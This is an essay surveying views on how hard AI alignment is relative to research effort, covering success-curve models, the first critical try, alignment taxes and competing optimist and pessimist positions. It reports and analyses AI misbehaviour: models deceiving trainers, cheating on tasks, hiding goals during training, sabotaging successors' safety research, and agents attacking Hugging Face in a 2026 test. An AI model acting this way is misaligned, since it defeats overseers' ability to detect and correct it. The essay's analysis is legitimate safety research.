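Dickens gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction if alignment is easy and methods that work on weaker systems also work on a superintelligence. He thinks a steam-engine-sized problem in general is more dangerous than this favourable case, but he gives no number for it. Since the favourable case assumes the methods work, most of the 10% is presumably the risk that a developer doesn't use them properly.

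Several commenters replied that Dickens was describing a harder problem than Olah's steam engine. One thought a charitable reading of the scale already includes the difficulty of getting things right the first time. Another took "steam engine" to mean worlds where people don't have to get things right the first time, and added that developers will probably train many smaller systems of similar design before a superintelligence, so the process would be more gradual than in Dickens's story. On another forum, Vasco Grilo asked whether Dickens was assuming something like an all-powerful civilisation with unrelated values suddenly showing up on Earth. Dickens answered "Something like that, yeah", and added that superintelligence would have more autonomy than any earlier technology.

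The commenters are right if the marks are kinds of problem, because engineers can get a steam engine wrong many times. If the marks are amounts of work, Dickens is right that a small total doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose alignment takes 20,000 person-years, including 1,000 spent studying how a superintelligence goes wrong. Researchers could do the other 19,000 perfectly and still have a system that is unsafe to run. The last 1,000 would be possible only after running it, when it might be too late.

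Steam engineers had two centuries of boiler explosions to learn from, so their 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work probably improved safety more than the same amount of work would have without them. Another commenter, RohanS, argued more generally that alignment is hard to compare with any of Olah's examples if most of its difficulty comes from not being able to iterate.

In a comment on the same essay, Seth Herd suggested that optimists often ask whether people could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they will. Estimates in person-years are better suited to the optimists' question.

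### Turning an uncertain total into a success curve

Roger forecasts that alignment might be 25% done in five years, which is different from a 25% chance of success. If alignment needed exactly 100,000 person-years, the chance of success would be zero at 25,000 and at 99,000, and 100% at 100,000. Because nobody knows the total that precisely, the chance of success rises gradually with the work done instead of jumping from zero to 100%.

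Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, an Oxford lecture, presented simple models for problems like this. An essay by Cotton-Barratt on the same topic sets out the mathematics, and one of its examples is the problem of writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, the amount of resources that solves it completely, and that anything less achieves nothing. When people don't know *D* even to within a factor of ten, he suggests spreading their belief evenly over a logarithmic scale. *D* is then as likely to lie between 20,000 and 40,000 as between 200,000 and 400,000. If *D* lies somewhere between *l* and *u*, the chance of success after *w* person-years is

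*S*(*w*) = log(*w*/*l*) / log(*u*/*l*).

Suppose alignment needs between 10,000 and 10 million person-years. This range is only an illustration, but it runs from less work than steam engine safety took to more than Apollo took. The top is a thousand times the bottom, or about ten doublings. If the required amount is equally likely to fall within any of them, each doubling of the work adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

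| Total work done (person-years) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% |
| 20,000 | 10% |
| 40,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1 million | 67% |
| 10 million | 100% |

The range describes the problem and doesn't forecast what society will do, but it still gives the probability of success as a function of work alone. Extra work raises that probability most early on. Another 1,000 person-years adds about 0.7 percentage points when the field has done 20,000, but only about 0.014 when it has done a million.

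Roger's growth rates can now be used to estimate the chance of success instead of the percentage done. Suppose the field has done 10,000 person-years so far. Five more years at 20% growth bring the total to 25,000 and the chance of success to 13%. Five years at 50% growth bring them to 40,000 and 20%. Ten years at 20% growth bring them to about 62,000 and 26%, so in this example five extra years help more than faster hiring. Ten years at 50% growth bring them to about 265,000 and 47%. These estimates assume that every person-year is equally useful, no matter who does the work or when, which Cotton-Barratt acknowledges is a simplification.

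The even spread also fits some problems badly, such as those with a large, predictable minimum of work. Roger expects alignment to end with a long, painstaking stage in which people keep reducing the chance of failure until it is low enough to bet humanity's future on. If that stage alone took 50,000 person-years, the chance of success at 40,000 would be zero, whatever the formula gives. The range also assumes that alignment is possible. If there is a 20% chance that it isn't, each doubling adds only 8 points.

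As people work on a problem without solving it, they rule out the easiest cases they had in mind. If the field did 100,000 person-years of work and failed, the total needed could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million, and each further doubling of the work would add about 15 percentage points to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt applies this update only where people would recognise success. With alignment they might not, because a misaligned system can pass the tests too. The field could do enough work and still worry that it hadn't. It could also do too little, believe it had finished, and go ahead with the first critical try using an unaligned system.

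## Pessimists: too hard for the time and attempts available

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects developers to run an unaligned superintelligence. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and he and its president, Nate Soares, are probably the best-known pessimists about alignment. They think people could solve alignment with enough time and enough chances to fail, but that we aren't on course to get either. People sometimes mistake this for the view that alignment is impossible.

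### Possible in principle

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, explains what he means by "difficult". In the version MIRI published in May 2025, he says he would accept an AI that carried out some hugely valuable task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or for an AI that shares human values exactly. He claims that even an AI that meets this standard is out of reach "in practice, using the techniques we actually have".

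Yudkowsky thinks that *S*(*x*\*) is close to zero for about the weakest standard of success anyone would accept, so his pessimism doesn't come from setting a high standard. He says the same of any other path we could easily switch to, which means he is describing a stretch of the success curve around the present level of supply.

He thinks the curve is high much further along. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turned out to work, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a fragile function called a sigmoid. Its replacement, max(*x*, 0), is much simpler and works much better, but researchers took a long time to find it. On this view, discovering the method is the hard part of alignment, and applying it might be easy.

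Yudkowsky also says that none of the difficulties on his list would be impossible for human scientists who had 100 years and unlimited retries. This separates him from Yampolskiy, who thinks that no amount of work would keep people in control. But it concedes less than it seems to, because nobody gets a second attempt after going extinct. Time and retries are different resources, and *AGI Ruin* discusses what happens when people have only one of them:

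| | One critical try | Unlimited safe retries |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited time** | Our situation, in which he expects us to fail | A grave threat to humanity by historical standards |
| **Unlimited time** | A grave threat to humanity by historical standards | People work out the answer in about a century |

A pause in AI development gives people more time but no retries. Yudkowsky should therefore expect alignment to stay dangerous even after a very long pause, though less dangerous than now.

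### Which claims depend on resources

Pessimists often pair a claim about the problem with one about our situation, so it helps to separate the two. The table paraphrases claims from *AGI Ruin* and MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI.

| Claim | Where | What it assumes about resources |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing makes an aligned superintelligence impossible in principle | *AGI Ruin* | Nothing |
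| Intelligence has a simple core that training can find, but alignment doesn't | *AGI Ruin* | Nothing |
| An AI that perfectly maximised people's ratings would kill them, because people make systematic mistakes | *AGI Ruin* | Nothing, though it applies only to AIs that pursue ratings |
| Nobody knows how to give an AI particular inner goals | *AGI Ruin* | Current training methods |
| A billion dollars would produce mostly noise | *AGI Ruin* | The present research field, which can't recognise real progress |
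| Building superintelligence would probably cause human extinction | *The Problem* | Anything like current understanding and methods |
| The odds of aligning a superintelligence are extraordinarily low | *The Problem* | Somebody builds it within a decade |
| The chance of extinction is upward of 90% | *The Problem* | Governments make no aggressive response soon |

The claims that assume nothing about resources are reasons to think the problem is hard, but they don't show how much work it takes. If an AI that maximises ratings would be lethal, for example, developers need to give it some other goal, which could take a year or a century. The pessimists conclude that "we are going to fail" because they also think people have little time, one critical try and poor methods.

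Yudkowsky's billion-dollar claim is that more money would achieve little, at least while the field can't tell good work from bad. Someone could accept everything else in *AGI Ruin* but reject this claim, and hiring more researchers would then look much more attractive.

Unlike the other numbers, the 90% in the last row is the chance of extinction if governments don't respond aggressively, and it also depends on when and how companies build superintelligence. If there is an 80% chance that governments don't respond aggressively, the chance that they don't and everyone dies is 72% (0.8 × 0.9). The total risk is higher if extinction is also possible after an aggressive response, but the 90% doesn't measure that possibility.

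Yudkowsky thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting from "certain to kill everyone" to "less than certain", and that only slightly more effort would then probably bring the risk under 5%. If so, the curve is flat for a long way and then very steep. He doesn't argue for the steep part, and someone who, like Roger, expects alignment to need years of patient checking at the end would draw the curve quite differently.

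### How much longer a careful project takes

Five years before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky tried to define one part of the difficulty more exactly. Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), an entry on the reference site Arbital, compares two projects:

- A responsible project builds an aligned advanced AI. It hurries where it can, but it is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%.
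- A corner-cutting project builds an unaligned superintelligence as fast as it can.

Both projects have the same ideas about how to make AI capable, and similar computing resources. Yudkowsky claims that the responsible project will normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, the responsible one takes at least

*T* + min(0.5*T*, 2).

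A two-year project takes at least three years, and a four-year project at least six. For longer projects the minimum delay stays at two years, so a ten-year project takes at least twelve, or 20% longer.

This defines an alignment tax measured in time. We can infer very little from it about how hard alignment is for society as a whole, and the entry notes that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice. The definition doesn't specify how far the real delay exceeds the minimum, how much earlier research the responsible project can draw on, or whether money could shorten the delay. It also assumes a success rate, and a project that wanted a 90% chance of success would presumably need longer than one that accepted 25%.

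Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of engineering. Space probes need unusually thorough testing because nobody can repair them after launch. NASA has written almost bug-free software, but at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would work faster if they operated on large plants and could kill one in ten. These examples make a 50% delay plausible, though some show extra cost rather than extra time. A rich company could pay a hundred reviewers to work at once, but it can't speed up a long test that has to run from start to finish.

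The entry is also from 2017, and many of the precautions it lists suit an AI that programmers assemble from parts they can inspect. Today's developers instead train one large model, and some of the work that makes it follow instructions also makes it a better product. That overlap might lower the tax. But the change in method might also mean that a responsible project would have to build a different kind of AI, which would raise the tax.

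Whether a given delay is fatal depends on the project's lead time. *AGI Ruin* guesses that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. On that timeline, a leader who needs one extra year to make its system safe has enough time, but one who needs three doesn't, even if both face the same technical problem.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the first critical try.

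He explains the idea with space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander knew that nobody could visit Mars to repair it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to correct the error. Developers who plan to correct a superintelligence after they have switched it on would face the same risk, and the superintelligence may also resist correction.

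NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew all the relevant physics and had tested what they could, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. Yudkowsky expects the change from safe AI systems to dangerous ones to be far larger than the change from a laboratory to space. He compares testing weak AIs to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since the person may well behave differently when there is something worth stealing.

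Several researchers have objected that people can learn a great deal before the critical try. Yudkowsky answers that the whole project is the critical try, however many experiments it includes. A shoe company can redesign its shoe as often as it likes, but it usually gets only one chance to become a successful business before its money runs out.

This reply doesn't really answer the strongest version of the objection. Sam Marks, one of the researchers commenters quoted, accepts that there will be critical tries. He thinks AI has some probability of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that probability. If there are five levels with a 10% risk at each, the chance of getting through them all is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If preparation halves the risk at each level, the chance rises to 77%. Yudkowsky's view is closer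 to a case where one level carries a 95% risk that earlier work barely reduces, so the chance of success is no more than about 5%, however well the other levels go.

Marks and another commenter rightly called this a quantitative disagreement about how much the lessons from weaker systems carry over. The space probes show that careful people can fail at a new task after a lot of practice on similar ones, but we can't infer from them how similar a superintelligence will be to earlier systems.

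The critical try is partly a feature of the problem itself that no institution can change. One commenter defined it as an attempt that is likely to prevent further attempts, and distinguished it from a time limit. If an asteroid is approaching and there is time to launch two missions, people can learn from the first. If the only defence is a shield near the Earth, they won't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, however early they finish it. A misaligned superintelligence resembles the shield, since it could stop people from trying again and nobody can safely run one as a test.

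But institutions have a lot of control over how hard the critical try is. Developers can increase their systems' abilities in small steps or large ones, and they can spend a month or ten years studying each system before building the next. They can keep a new system under tight security or connect it to the internet on the first day. These choices affect how different the first dangerous system is from anything they have handled before.

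Institutions also affect how powerful that first system has to be. *AGI Ruin* argues that the AI must not only behave well but also perform a "pivotal act", a task large enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AI. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a rough indication of the power required. He argues that a weaker AI would be safer but wouldn't stop a less careful company from building an unaligned one six months later.

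This requirement exists because a less careful company could build superintelligence. If governments could reliably prevent that, nobody would need an AI powerful enough to do it, and researchers could work on weaker systems for as long as they liked. The technical problem Yudkowsky describes is so hard partly because he assumes that governments won't do this.

### How much time would be enough

In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky made that assumption explicit. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and kept its powerful computers in one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem," he said. He called alignment a technical problem because he assumed coordination would stay low. In another exchange, he told people who hoped policy would solve the problem to start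 with something easier, such as banning research that makes viruses more dangerous.

By March 2023 he was asking for the coordination he had ruled out. In his *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities at the time. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the weak sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take "at least half that long", which would be 30 years or more. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from comparing two fields, not from estimating the work, but it does show the scale he has in mind, on which a six-month pause would be far too short.

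When a LessWrong user later described MIRI's move from technical research towards policy, Yudkowsky replied that he still wasn't a great optimist about policy and that "There is just nothing else left." His view of what researchers could do without governments had apparently changed more than his view of what governments will do.

Yudkowsky hopes that people will use the 30 years to make humans more intelligent, for example through genetics, and then let the smarter people work on alignment. This would raise the quality of the research as well as the amount, which might matter a great deal if alignment depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, or if, as Soares argues, much of the research has to happen in sequence. A commenter on *Irretrievability* worried that engineered geniuses could turn out to be psychopaths and wipe out everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed that mistakes in engineering people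 could also be irreversible, but thought the problem significantly easier than AI alignment.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's only condition is that somebody builds a superintelligence, but the book's argument also assumes that it is built with anything like current techniques and understanding. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, identifies three explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The third premise is about the plans people have now. The second sounds like a claim about any superintelligence, but it must also assume current techniques, or it would contradict Yudkowsky's view that an aligned one is possible.

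Yudkowsky wants a global halt. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes him as saying that some Anthropic employees are better than OpenAI's managers, but that the law should treat all the companies the same. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that shutting down one company or one country's data centres wouldn't change where things are heading, and he calls for a global treaty restricting the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI.

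MIRI's governance researchers published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify their use. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, while leaving many present uses of AI alone. *AGI Ruin* had already given the reason for restricting research as well as chips: if powerful countries merely hold back together, they delay the deadline but don't remove it, because hardware and software keep improving.

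Suppose, for example, that a superintelligence would take 1,000 times as much computation as the agreement allows, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After ten years the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 1,024, and somebody could build a superintelligence without breaking the limit. If the ban on research slowed the halving to once every three years, the limit would last about thirty years.

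The agreement has no fixed end date and is meant to last until AI development can go ahead without these dangers. That is sensible if nobody knows how long alignment will take, but it also means that the agreement's supporters and opponents could disagree indefinitely about whether it was still necessary.

### Could the pessimists turn out to be wrong?

Critics complain that nothing could count against this position. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the arguments for AI catastrophe. Measuring difficulty relative to effort seems to make the position even harder to test. If someone builds an aligned superintelligence after a 20-year pause, pessimists can say that the 20 years made the difference, and if today's models behave well, they can say that these models aren't dangerous yet. For instance, Transformer's *No, alignment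 isn’t solved* reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than people feared, but that the hardest problem remains untouched because the models aren't really superhuman.

One commenter on the essay by Barnett and his colleagues replied that it is wrong to consider only empirical evidence. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out that the pessimists were mistaken. A better reply is that a claim about difficulty relative to effort makes different predictions for different amounts of time, and some of those predictions are bold.

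Suppose a pessimist gives people a 5% chance of aligning superintelligence within ten years and a 50% chance within thirty, while an optimist says 80% and 95%. If people succeed within ten years, the pessimist should lose a lot of credibility, because the optimist gave that outcome 16 times the probability. If success takes the full thirty years, their probabilities for that outcome are much closer. Crediting success to extra time is an excuse only if the pessimist never said how much time would be enough. MIRI's statement that the odds are extraordinarily low within a decade is specific enough to be proved wrong, and Yudkowsky has made it easier to refute by counting any survivors as success.

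If the pessimists are right, nobody would survive to record the result of this test. Evidence from weaker systems would be more useful because it would arrive earlier, and *AGI Ruin* contains predictions about such systems. Yudkowsky expects that faults developers suppress in one system may return in a more capable one, and that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts will partly teach it to hide them. He also guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs start to deceive their developers on purpose. Researchers have already reported early forms of deception, so if his guess is right, many new kinds of problem should still appear.

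Researchers can fix a fault in one generation of models and check whether the next generation needs a new fix. If the same fixes kept working through several large increases in ability, and few new problems appeared, Yudkowsky's view would become less likely. This would be weaker evidence than results from superintelligence itself, because he thinks the last increase differs from all the earlier ones. Still, a pessimist who is confident that fixes won't carry over to a superintelligence should expect at least some of them to fail before then.

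The pessimists' numbers are harder to defend than their general picture. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because the difficulty of alignment is still an open question. Having one critical try and little time is a good reason to expect trouble, but expecting near-certain failure also requires believing that experience with weaker systems will help very little. Marks is right that the *Irretrievability* essay doesn't establish how much that experience will help.

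## Optimists: solvable at a modest extra cost, with feedback

People usually count Paul Christiano among the optimists, but he accepts much of the pessimists' case. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he agrees that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He doesn't expect a warning sign that everyone accepts, and he says COVID-19 lowered his confidence that people will rise to a new challenge when the stakes are high. He also agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try.

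Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn before the one critical try. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they can't yet meet but can work toward. Christiano thinks alignment is unusual because developers can build valuable products without solving it, so nothing forces them to stop and do the work. He concludes that having one critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. Yudkowsky agrees that there is only one critical try, but thinks it accounts for most of the technical danger.

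Christiano also thinks we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, because society has put very little effort into it. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, but he regards that as weak evidence about what a full-sized research field could do. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk near 10% and said much better preparation might cut it to 5%. On those numbers, people would probably succeed without the extra effort, though it could halve the risk.

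### The alignment tax

Optimists often think developers will be able to align AI, and ask whether they will pay the alignment tax, the extra cost of doing so. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. People can find ways to pay it, for example by persuading developers or helping them to coordinate. They can also reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

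markovial and Dakara, who wrote the Alignment Forum's entry on the tax, describe its two limits. With no tax, an aligned system is as good as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system would cost all of its performance, which for practical purposes makes alignment impossible.

Jan Leike wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* while working at OpenAI, and he now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

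| Tax | What it measures | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How much worse the aligned model is, or how much extra computing it needs to catch up | Always running a model twice and keeping the better answer is a 100% tax |
| Development | Researchers' time, computing and paid human feedback | InstructGPT probably cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | Calendar time from the raw model to a sufficiently aligned one | About nine months for GPT-3, and later about three |

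The performance tax can be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw language models, because raw models continue a text instead of helping the user. On average, human raters even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses the possibility that alignment could pay for itself in this way. If so, companies would align their models out of self-interest, at least in the respects that customers notice.

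Leike doesn't expect this to continue indefinitely. OpenAI cut its nine months to three by reusing data and code, but he warns that more capable models will eventually need different techniques, and developers haven't finished building the infrastructure for them. He also thinks that in a competitive market where customers can switch suppliers easily, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted those competitors, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

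He treats the search for a permanent solution differently. Suppose one method would align AI at every level of capability, and discovering it costs *X* dollars. If humanity can raise *Y* dollars before it is too late, all that matters is whether *Y* is greater than *X*. This measures difficulty relative to effort, with money as the only resource, so a tax that doubled *X* would be harmless as long as *Y* was much larger.

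### The same tax with two different leads

Suppose a developer has trained a powerful model and needs three more months to align it. In one case the developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and in another it is one month ahead. The rival doesn't plan to spend any time on alignment.

With the six-month lead, the developer can spend three months on alignment and still release its system three months before the rival has anything comparable. With the one-month lead, the rival overtakes it after a month and has the more advanced system on the market for the next two. The developer may therefore skip the work, and even if it does the work, the first system released at that level of ability will be unaligned.

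The model, its faults and the remedy are the same in both worlds, but someone who saw only the outcomes might conclude that alignment was easy in the first and hard in the second. A developer can spend *T* extra months on alignment and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than *T*, and the length of that lead depends on its competitors.

Christiano's two approaches affect different sides of this comparison. Better tools reduce *T*. On Leike's figures, they shortened the work enough for a developer six months ahead to finish it before a rival caught up, which it couldn't have done without them. Coordination preserves the lead. If the rival also agreed to spend three months on alignment, the developer with the one-month lead could do the work and still be a month ahead.

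### Harder than building something dangerous

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that look good enough to deploy. He gives a 40% probability to one of the report's premises, that the aligned systems will be much harder to build. By "aligned" he means roughly that a system wouldn't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it would meet in use.

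The 40% is conditional on two earlier premises. One is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced skills, can make and carry out plans, and understands its strategic situation (65%). The other is that people will have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%). The chance that all three premises hold is therefore about 21%.

Carlsmith's premise that aligned AI systems would be much harder to build than the alternative doesn't account for the resources society supplies. The premise would be true if aligned systems took a year and the alternative took a month, or if aligned systems took a century and the alternative took a decade. The second case is far more dangerous if people have twenty years.

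It also depends on work that people haven't done yet. A developer who builds such a system in 2065 might inherit decades of alignment research, and one who builds it in 2030 would inherit much less. The 40% must be some kind of average over these cases, so it includes a forecast of how much research people will have done by the time someone builds the system.

Carlsmith first estimated the chance of disaster at about 5%, by multiplying the 40% by five other probabilities. The last three are a 65% chance that some misaligned systems are deployed and do over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, a 40% chance that this grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered, and a 95% chance that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In another essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he includes competitiveness,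 roughly whether safe systems can keep up with less safe ones, as one of the components of solving the problem.

### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

In 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, wrote a detailed reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity.

Yudkowsky compared training to evolution, which favoured having descendants but produced people who invented contraception. Pope answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it directly. Human values do appear in language models' training data, and developers can penalise behaviour they dislike as soon as they see it.

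Pope also thought new methods for making AI more capable would usually work with existing alignment techniques, as they had in the past, and that any problems combining them would be ordinary engineering problems. He rejected the comparison with computer security, where every weakness attracts an attacker, because a model in training isn't usually looking for its own weaknesses. Yudkowsky had said that if he was wrong about alignment, it would probably turn out even harder than he expected. Pope thought this was backwards, since learning that someone has overestimated a difficulty is a reason to lower the estimate.

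Pope argued that developers could avoid some bad behaviour by not rewarding it. One commenter pointed out that he seemed to assume developers would be aiming for alignment, and asked what would happen if somebody did reward bad behaviour. Pope's arguments also depend on developers recognising bad behaviour, which becomes harder as models produce work that people struggle to check.

Pope was defending AI trained mostly to predict text, with a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward). His reply is therefore better evidence about the models of 2023 than about systems trained at length to pursue goals in the world.

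### Hubinger's case for staying worried

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger is hopeful about current models. He says that if he had to choose between the values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and those of a typical human, each after ideal reflection, he would probably choose Claude, though it would be close. People can still read what current models do and judge whether it is acceptable. But Hubinger thinks alignment may well be a problem the size of the Apollo program.

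In early 2024 he had given three ways that a model might develop bad goals, with a probability that each would be a catastrophic problem. His post revisits them:

| How a model might become misaligned | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5%, since larger models have remained predictors |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character from among those the model can imitate | 10–15% | It has happened, but so far in easily detected forms |
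| Long training on tasks in the world produces an agent that seeks power and hides its goals | 20–25% | Researchers have barely encountered it, and it still worries him most |

The first row is his most encouraging evidence, though he never thought most of the danger was there. The evidence in the second row is mixed. Models have deceived their trainers and cheated on tasks, but they have usually written down their bad reasoning where people could read it. Researchers have also found partial remedies, such as inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that a particular kind of cheating is allowed so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more broadly.

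Hubinger thinks these successes come from the easy version of the problem. When people can check whether a model is misaligned, they can try a fix and see whether it works. They can't do this if the model is too clever for them to evaluate or good at hiding its motives. He also expects stronger models to imitate more dangerous characters. A weak model can't convincingly imitate a superintelligence, so training selects against the attempt, but a strong model might do it well.

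The third row matters most because companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on long tasks, such as running a business, that reward it for gathering resources and influence. An AI with long-term goals might then behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals.

Hubinger says "we're very much up to that challenge" only about the easy, steam-engine case. He first wrote the post for his colleagues, so "we" most naturally means Anthropic, and the claim is that one company, with its staff and money, can handle that level of difficulty. He adds that failing in that case would be embarrassing but possible.

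He doesn't say the same about the hard case, where he wants developers to test their methods on "model organisms". These are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, so they know what is wrong and can tell whether a fix has worked. Developers would then need a training process they trusted to work the first time on a model they couldn't evaluate. He also hopes that AI will do much of the research, but he worries that there won't be enough time for that at the end if companies are racing.

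In a reply to the post, Garriga-Alonso said that Anthropic was doing so well that other safety researchers should do something else, but that "we'd be in terrible shape" if all of them quit. His earlier essay left open what would happen with much less effort, and the reply suggests he thinks the chance of success would fall sharply. He expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly smarter successor.

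Hubinger answered that a misaligned model wouldn't need to take over the world by itself. If companies use it to design its successor, it could sabotage their safety research and pass its own goals on to the successor. He also argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another commenter said this depends on the units. If the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the gap in hours grows, but each step is still a doubling. Neither could say which measure shows how hard it is for one model to supervise the next.

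### What the optimists need society to supply

Leike is still hopeful, with reservations. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved," Transformer quotes him as saying in 2026. He thinks developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models, but that with today's models they are still doing alignment "on easy mode". His view and those of the other optimists rely on some or all of these:

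- Repeated attempts. Garriga-Alonso thinks people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over.
- Visible failures. Somebody has to notice that a model is misaligned and understand what went wrong.
- Gradual growth. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI as its intelligence increases, so alignment methods never have to survive a drastic jump.
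- Developers who pay the tax. Someone has to delay a release or accept a less capable product when the safety work requires it.

The case for gradual growth rests partly on how models already generalise. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in programming and in other languages. This makes it more plausible that an early human-level system would keep following instructions when it had more power. But the models in these tests had no chance to take control, so the results can't show what a model would do if it had that chance.

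All four depend on what companies do. Even gradual growth does, since companies choose the size of each step. The computer scientist Stuart Russell agrees that safe, aligned AI is possible but, according to Transformer, thinks companies won't build it without regulation.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is an exception because his optimism depends little on future research. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His optimism still depends on how people will use the methods they already have.

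### From 50% to 5%

A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* guessed that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on huge amounts of ordinary machine learning research. The commenter meant the kind of research people do today, with some further conceptual work but no deep new understanding of intelligence.

The estimate assumes that researchers would do most of the work when they had powerful AIs to experiment on, shortly before the danger became acute. The commenter didn't think spending a billion dollars immediately would achieve the same thing, because the work is hard to check and hard to scale up. Yudkowsky also doubts that a billion dollars would buy much, but he is far less hopeful about what skilled people could do later.

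Another commenter replied that a 90% reduction "can't be right", because the different lines of research would tend to succeed or fail together. Ten measures that each removed a fifth of the remaining risk would together remove 89% of the original risk, but only if each one worked regardless of the others. Some of the planned experiments would use an AI that might be misaligned to help train a more powerful one. If the first AI sabotaged the work, many of the measures could fail at once.

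The critic also thought that much of the risk would come from mistakes in keeping such an AI under control, and expected a world full of these experiments to be "pure chaos". The critic would rather work out how to build a limited, well-understood AI now. Since both commenters admitted that the size of the benefit was unclear, the 5% is best read as one person's guess about excellent execution, not a forecast of what AI companies will do.

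### The test from 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. This counts against relying on visible failures, because the developer was slow to notice even a drastic action in the real world.

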